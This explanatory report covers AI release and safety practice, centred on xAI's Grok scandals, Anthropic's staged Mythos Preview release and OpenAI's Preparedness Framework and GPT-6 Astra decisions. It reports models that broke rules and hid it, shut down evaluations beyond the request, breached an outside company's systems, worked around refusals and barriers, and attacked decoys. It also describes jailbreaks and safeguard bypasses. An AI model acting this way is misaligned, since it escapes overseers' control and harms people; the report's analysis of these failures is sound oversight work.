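Google published its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. The day before, its Grok chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler on X, Musk's social network. People can use Grok through an app and a website, but xAI also runs an X account, @grok, which replies publicly when a user tags it, so a bad answer can reach people who never asked Grok anything. The following winter, the account posted millions of sexualised images, many of which were altered photographs of real people. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence.

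### The July 2025 update

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code behind the @grok account. The Post Millennial quoted the company's explanation that the change added "deprecated instructions", meaning old ones xAI no longer intended to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that, according to xAI, the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. By 8 July Grok was writing antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler".

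xAI deleted posts and added a safeguard. It had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", it said that evening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). It launched Grok 4 the next night and explained the failure publicly two days after that.

xAI published Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could look for the cause themselves. Willison first suspected two published lines. One told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased, and the other told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI instead blamed a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. Anyone checking them for dangerous instructions would have missed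 the one that xAI held responsible.

xAI had already had two warnings that year. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed the change after users noticed it. In May another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. xAI then promised constant monitoring and new controls on who could edit the prompt. The July instructions arrived through a code update, which the controls on prompt editing might not have covered.

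### Why new instructions can undo trained behaviour

Safety training makes a model less likely to write a hateful answer but doesn't remove its ability to write one. The model has also learned to follow its system prompt, so an instruction there that favours offensive answers can make them likely again.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of a hateful reply to a provocative post are 1 to 10 before safety training. Safety training divides the odds by 1,000, making them 1 to 10,000. A new instruction then multiplies them by 200, making them 1 to 50. If the chatbot answers 100,000 such posts a day, hateful replies rise from about 10 to about 2,000 a day, even though the model is unchanged. Grok's tendency to adopt views from the posts around it would have raised the odds further where those posts were extremist.

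Ian Bicking thought it was credulous to blame a system prompt, because other models cannot be pushed into racism this way, and Willison added this objection to his post. In the example, safety training that divided the odds of a hateful reply by a million would leave them at 1 to 50,000 after the same instruction, or about two hateful replies a day. xAI may therefore be right about what triggered the posts without explaining why Grok was so easy to push.

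Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also suspected the model. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes her saying that a fix would probably require retraining, and that new filters and prompts were only "Band-Aids". She guessed that the July update was a "soft launch" of Grok 4, but xAI's explanation does not support this. Her doubts about the training do fit the farewell post of Norman Mu, who led an xAI safety team until early 2026. He listed "our first several iterations of safety training" among the team's milestones. He gave no dates, but the phrase suggests that xAI started this work late.

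Companies often skip the tests they run on new models when they change a prompt, because the change looks minor. A new model takes months to train and has a name, a launch date and usually a system card. An engineer can change a prompt in minutes and reverse it just as quickly, so a company may treat the change as routine maintenance, even though reversing it does nothing for people who have already read the posts.

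A useful test can be quick. If the odds of a hateful reply to each provocative post were 1 to 50, a test of 200 such posts would have about a 98% chance of producing at least one. xAI has not said whether it ran such a test before the July update.

### Grok 4's late model card

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report for Grok 4 "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported similar criticism from Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek usually published such reports. Both critics worked for competitors, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier, but they were right that xAI had given outsiders nothing to check.

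xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, 42 days after the launch. Google took 22 days to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI took 87 for GPT-4o. xAI's Risk Management Framework, its first official safety policy, has the same date as the Grok 4 card and sets two numerical criteria for release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

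The limit on lying is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of test cases would pass. The framework concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI, so a model could meet both criteria and still post antisemitic jokes or edit photographs to undress people. When xAI released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) advertised the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". The phrase compares the safeguards with those of the company's earlier models and does not commit it to a particular standard.

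### Millions of sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images. On X, a user could reply to someone else's photograph, tag @grok and ask it to put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok posted the result publicly. From late December, users made an enormous number of these requests, mostly targeting women and sometimes children.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many sexualized images Grok made. The newspaper's figures appear in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and the nonprofit's appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

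| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 11 days, 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of adults and children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million, including 23,000 that appeared to show children |

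The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images, used AI to help classify them, and found 12,995 that were sexualised. It then applied that share to all 4.6 million images. Sampling error alone would put the resulting total off by only about 1% either way. The estimate of 23,000 for children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

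Classification errors could matter more, since it is hard to judge a person's age from a picture and "sexualised" covers images from swimwear to explicit poses. The totals also do not show how many images were made from photographs of real people, or how many of those people had consented. Even the newspaper's lower figure is about 200,000 images a day.

Oregon's justice department said that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children identified in the study were still publicly accessible at least a week later (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). xAI and X also sent more reports of suspected child exploitation to the national American tip line, up from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

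### The restrictions of January 2026

X first announced, on 9 January, that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images, but The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that other users could still undress people in images. Virginia later argued in a lawsuit that charging for the tool "simply made that generation profitable", as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Requiring payment may discourage casual abuse and make users easier to identify, but it doesn't reduce the harm an image does to the person in it.

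On 14 January X announced that the @grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Politis' *'X' Rated* noted that this applied to subscribers too. Later that month, however, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing real people in images.

By November 2026, the company said classifiers screened every prompt before Grok generated an image and checked every image afterwards. It also said it kept adjusting these protections as abusers changed tactics.

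### What the authorities have done

Malaysia and Indonesia acted fastest, announcing temporary bans on Grok in January. Both had restored access by early February.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. One of its questions was whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). But the law limited Ofcom's power over images made with standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported. The investigation therefore covers the spread of images on X and leaves out xAI, which made the tool. The British privacy regulator is investigating separately, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*

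Ofcom announced in February that its own researchers would test X and Grok, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content, as its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains. Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

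The European Union's case also concerns what X did before release. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 26 January, lists a duty to send the Commission a special risk assessment before deploying Grok features with a critical impact on X's risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok belonged in those reports because it was part of X's service or a closely related system. The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

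California's attorney general announced an investigation in January, but Barmann found no public update by late November (*Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Both complaints rely heavily on press investigations, so they add little independent evidence about xAI's internal decisions.

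### Looser limits by choice

Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate red teaming before release, filters on prompts and images, and independent evaluations. A company can omit such measures because it has run out of time or because it doesn't want the restrictions.

There is good evidence that xAI wanted Grok to be less restricted. It marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", and later offered a "Spicy" mode that turned images into sexualised video clips. Virginia's complaint quotes published prompts in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. If the quotations are accurate, the prompts are stronger evidence of xAI's motives than the states' own descriptions, because xAI wrote them for Grok to follow.

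The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that in spring 2025 xAI asked staff who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and disturbing material. The newspaper obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. ForkLog, summarizing the investigation, reports that Musk had a new measure of success, "user activity seconds", and that X's safety staff repeatedly warned that AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. For most of 2025, xAI had only two or three people working to prevent serious harms.

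Public warnings also appeared three months before the image tools reached all users. In September 2025, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025) summarised a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve of them described encountering large amounts of explicit material, including users' requests for AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

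The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that former employees also told The Verge that colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. "Zero" is an exaggeration, since xAI had a safety team, a framework and some model cards by then, but the small staff and the waiver make the general complaint credible.

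xAI has a reasonable case for some of this. Adults can lawfully read and write sexual fiction, and a chatbot that refuses controversial political questions may simply be reflecting its developer's opinions. Babuschkin defended publishing the system prompts so that users could see what xAI was asking Grok to do, which is more openness than many competitors offered. During his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk answered a lawyer's suggestion that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material by saying that reading such things does not make someone racist or sexist, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported. That is true of a person, but a language model needs further training not to repeat the worst of what it has read.

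None of these arguments justifies undressing a stranger without consent, and xAI does not claim they do. In its November statement it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said nonconsensual explicit images of real people had no place in Grok. It blamed users who had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Some users did share prompts for getting around Grok's limits. But Vergnolle notes that simple text requests had been enough to alter photographs of real people, so many users had few safeguards to get around.

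The two episodes therefore have different explanations. xAI did not intend the July 2025 posts, and a short test of the new instructions would probably have caught the problem. The company did choose to make Grok sexually permissive, and delaying the December release would have helped only if it had used the time to protect the people in the photographs. No public evidence shows that xAI planned such protections and dropped them to meet a deadline. X announced its block on revealing edits of real people five days after limiting the tool to subscribers, so lack of time is a poor explanation for releasing the tool without that block.

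## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: release to selected users first

xAI gave its image tools to every Grok user at once and restricted them afterwards. Anthropic took the opposite course with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that this was its most capable model so far and that the public would not get it. Instead, about 50 organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

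### What the model could do

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker crash a computer, steal data or take control. Finding the serious ones used to require scarce experts. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

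The measurements in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) support the claim of a large jump. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. The gap was wider in turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had done this with flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's defences.

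An outside group found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. But nobody was defending the network, and the model failed another simulation involving systems that control physical equipment. The tests therefore showed a danger to small, poorly protected networks and left the danger to well-defended ones uncertain.

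Anthropic reasoned that attackers and defenders could use the same skills, and that defenders needed time to make repairs before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many competitors would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Even a head start that short is useful, because flaws repaired during it stay repaired.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, as the company noted in the system card. Its leaders decided to on their own judgement and were equally free to reverse the decision.

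### Who got access, and on what terms

The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that built or maintained critical software also had access. Anthropic limited all these users to cybersecurity work. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Partners were to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

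Anthropic used classifiers to look for misuse in the partners' requests but did not block any of them, because defenders often have to do the same things as attackers. It also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could do lasting damage. In June it gave access to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, once each had met Anthropic's security requirements.

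The system card was more than 200 pages long and came out on the day of the announcement. Google, OpenAI and xAI had published system cards weeks late for models the public was already using.

### Staged rollout since GPT-2

In a staged rollout, a developer first releases a model to a small or selected group, then widens access depending on what it learns. OpenAI released GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February and larger versions in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

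In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer had initially withheld entirely from the public, though OpenAI had withheld only the larger versions of GPT-2. He thought the worry about GPT-2 was reasonable at the time but vague, whereas the danger from Mythos Preview was specific.

Each step in GPT-2's release was permanent. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own computers and share copies, so the developer cannot monitor its use, add a filter or withdraw it. People can also train their copy further until it stops refusing harmful requests. OpenAI could have stopped partway only by withholding the larger versions it had not yet published.

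A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model over the internet has much more control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* announced that the company was cutting off two newer models for all customers on 12 June 2026, the day it received the order. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July. Withdrawing a model prevents further use but cannot undo an attack already carried out with its help.

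OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and in 2020 began admitting software developers from a waitlist, which lasted almost a year and a half. Microsoft also used a waitlist for Bing Chat. For routine updates, companies often prefer to start with a small random share of users, much as OpenAI did when it tested its flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025.

In a vetted-user programme, the developer checks who people are and what they intend to do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reserved certain models for selected organisations. In May 2026, the company built on it with a larger programme, Daybreak, according to Turner's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* (2026). OpenAI's ordinary models have filters that block most cybersecurity requests. Daybreak removes many of these filters for approved users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity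 research program* (2026). In August, OpenAI added two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* reported that from September, individual participants also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who they are.

| Form of rollout | Examples | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
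|---|---|---|---|
| Larger versions in steps | GPT-2 | Misuse of the smaller versions | Abilities that only the largest version has |
| Waitlist | GPT-3, Bing Chat | Common faults and unexpected uses | Faults that affect people who would not sign up early |
| Percentage rollout | ChatGPT updates | Differences between the old and new versions in whatever the developer measures | Anything the developer does not measure |
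| Vetted users | Mythos Preview, Daybreak | How the model performs in expert hands with few restrictions | How hostile users would get around the public version's safeguards |

Vetted access can also become permanent. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a preview. In June, ITPro reported that OpenAI planned to launch the full version through a "continued limited release". In November, OpenAI offered a successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, through Daybreak. A programme like this protects the public from a dangerous version of a model, but it may never be used to test the version that the public gets.

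### How much use a preview needs

The formula for slips in Bing's long conversations, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance that a failure with probability p per conversation appears at least once in a preview of n conversations. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a preview of 10,000 has about a 9.5% chance of including it, and a preview of 300,000 has about a 95% chance. By the same formula, a developer that sees no failures in n conversations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean conversations, the model might still fail once in every 3,400, which would mean nearly 300 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations.

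The formula holds only if people in the preview use the chatbot as later users will. If the failure occurs once in 1,000 conversations with people in a mental health crisis, and such conversations make up 1% of public use, the overall rate is one in 100,000, as before. But if the preview went mainly to software engineers, perhaps only one conversation in 10,000 would involve someone in such a crisis. A preview of 300,000 conversations would then include 30 of them, and the chance of seeing the failure would fall from 95% to 3%.

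It also assumes that somebody notices the failure. If staff read only one conversation in 30, a preview of 300,000 conversations is no better than one of 10,000, and the chance of finding the failure drops back to 9.5%. User reports can help, but only if they reach someone who understands them, which did not happen with the complaints about Bing in India.

### What one day of tests missed

Anthropic released Mythos to its own staff first. Early signs in training suggested the model was very capable, so the company kept it out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team checked whether it might act against Anthropic's interests. Anthropic had not done this with a new model before. The team ran about a dozen quick assessments, including one that replayed a week of real staff requests, and found no evidence of hidden goals. Wider internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before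 the public announcement.

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. More rarely, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million sessions with the company's coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, Anthropic would have needed about three million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a case, far more than it could test in a day.

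The number of tests was one problem, but Anthropic also found that its automated tester was poor at imitating very long sessions, where the trouble tended to arise, and that the small group with access could not provide the variety of tasks found in ordinary work.

This case is good evidence for releasing in stages. Anthropic found the faults while only its staff and a few outside pilot users had the model, and it changed the training in response. All the most severe incidents involved earlier versions, and monitoring found no clear cover-ups by the final version. The staged release worked because software screened the sessions, so Anthropic did not have to rely on complaints. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had not understood how risky the early versions were when it gave them to its staff.

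### Too many flaws to repair

Anthropic learned more about software repair than about chatbots from the partners' use of the model. Its 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic had meanwhile scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, but they had repaired only 75, and some had asked it to slow down.

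The security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. His denial is hard to reconcile with results from outside the company. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that it found while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

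Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, although publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Anthropic partly answered it by publishing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints of the unpublished reports, so that others can later confirm what it knew in April. Schneier was also right that few of the flaws had been fixed. Five months into the programme, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings, of which about a tenth had reached a maintainer and 202 were marked as fixed. These figures apparently cover only the open-source scans, not repairs that partners made to their own products.

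### Who gets to defend themselves first

Selective access gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company outside the programme could not offer its customers what CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks could. Outsiders had little way to judge the selection, because Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

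Anthropic defends its selection by saying it chose organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of the June group, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Both developers have since widened access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Anthropic now lets security professionals apply for three levels of access through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which previously had one level and did not include Mythos models. Subsidies and open applications narrow the gap, but the developers still decide who qualifies. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over such work, which would answer the objection better than subsidised access does.

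Restricting access also delays defences at organisations without it. Power, water and healthcare organisations were poorly represented in the first group. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the June expansion went to countries friendly to the United States. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools.

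One reply is that repairs to shared software protect everyone who installs them, and that wider access would have produced more reports than maintainers could handle. This is convincing for open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, but less so for companies that can fix their own code. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. Some companies outside Glasswing could probably have used the stronger one well. The better argument for making them wait is that each additional organisation with access to the model is another place where an attacker might gain access to it.

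### From preview to public release in nine weeks

A company can also disguise an early launch as a preview. Google came close to this when it called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental while offering it to all its users. Mythos Preview was not a disguised launch, because only about 200 organisations had been given access by early June, and Anthropic had said that any general release would depend on better safeguards.

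On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet developed and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called "now robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 was as capable as the models Anthropic had been withholding. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient.

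Anthropic almost certainly did not build the safeguards in a week. It said that its own teams, outside companies and the American and British governments had red-teamed them for thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch. The 2 June statement was probably out of date or overcautious, but readers could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard, because it had published no measurable condition for the release.

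The safeguards were classifiers that passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, so it set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, including most questions about biology and chemistry. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Releasing a model with overly broad filters is a reasonable alternative to a delay, since users get a worse answer to some questions while the developer refines the filters.

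The evidence that the classifiers were ready was good but incomplete. Outside participants in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding faults, spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window. A longer window might have shown before the launch whether the institute could complete a universal jailbreak.

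Within three days of the launch, the US government learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that the company had trained a new classifier to block the technique in more than 99% of cases. The bypass therefore seems to have been minor. The Glasswing partners could hardly have discovered it during the preview, because Anthropic had not been blocking their requests.

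## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: releases delayed by the developer's own criteria

Anthropic's leaders held back Mythos Preview on their own judgement because no written policy required it, but OpenAI had a written rule when it faced a similar decision that summer. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. It paused some of the model's training, strengthened the safeguards and released the model on 3 September. Later that month it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

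### "High" and "Critical" capabilities

The rule comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 framework under which staff tested GPT-4o in a week. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the 2025 version the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Like its predecessor, it covers only catastrophic harm. OpenAI dropped the old "low" and "medium" ratings, which had played no practical part in its work, and set two thresholds in each of three areas.

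| Area | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory tools |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
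| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have sufficient safeguards before release | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards for this level, and apply them during development too |

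OpenAI summarised the difference as one between amplifying existing routes to severe harm and opening unprecedented ones.

The safeguards must address two dangers, malicious users and a misaligned model. OpenAI can obstruct malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or limiting access to trusted people. A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of its developer and users. To guard against this, OpenAI can look for evidence that the model follows instructions and does not deceive people, monitor its actions, and restrict what it can access.

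### Who decides, and when OpenAI can lower its requirements

Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for deeper investigation. A second report covers the safeguards. As under the 2023 rules, the group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive decides; he can accept whatever risk remains. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms.

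One clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that refusing to give attackers dangerous help protects few people when a rival's model already provides it. The argument against it is that the least careful company can then lead others to weaken their safeguards. As an invented example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of a certain kind of attack and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent so large a drop, but OpenAI itself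 would decide whether that condition was met.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. The advisory group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The clause's conditions, including the public announcement, do not apply to that assessment.

OpenAI did not rely on the adjustment clause to justify releasing GPT-6 Astra. It argued that the safeguards were good enough.

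### August 2026: the pauses

In July, during testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, which halted some of Astra's training. It also stopped research in which its most capable models could run code or reach the internet, then checked each task before allowing it to resume.

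On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that staff had concluded the night before that they could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power spent on running the models it covered. If the monitoring system raised its most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 18 August, many Astra tasks were still waiting for more secure environments, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run,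 meant for future versions of Astra. It restarted that run on 28 August.

These restrictions were substantial but fell short of the complete halt that the framework prescribes for a "Critical" model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued work that met its new controls. It could argue that "cannot rule out" was only a provisional finding, and that the safeguards were ready by the time it made a final one. However, OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way, so OpenAI was already building a "Critical" model while still working out what such a model required.

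### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI published the final finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The score was weaker evidence than it looked because Astra had probably encountered some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled.

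The better evidence came from tests on real software, in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a web browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal defences, so they had Astra attack the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

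Irregular, an outside security company, found a large improvement but somewhat less danger than OpenAI's own experts had. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI still gave Astra the stricter rating based on its own experts' results, which suggests that the company was not looking for a reason to avoid the extra requirements.

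OpenAI released Astra and its system card two days later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public got only part of Astra's hacking ability. With ordinary access, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a sample attack that demonstrates a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders.

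### What the added safety training achieved

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to stay within limits on its actions. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own tests.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests that used a jailbreak | 59% | 91.5% | Deliberately hostile prompts |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% | Simulated office work, at the highest reasoning effort |
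| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% | Mostly low-stakes tasks, at the highest reasoning effort |
| Attacked a decoy outside its assigned hacking task | 55.4% | 0% | The hardest tasks, without the usual cyber safeguards |
| Took a seriously unauthorised action in coding work | 73 cases | 34 cases | 54,218 replayed tasks from OpenAI staff, with simulated tools |

OpenAI created the second and third tests after finishing Astra's training, so the model could not have learned the answers. It designed the decoy test after the July breach and did not train the model on copies of it, though it penalised cheating in other tasks. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in these tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

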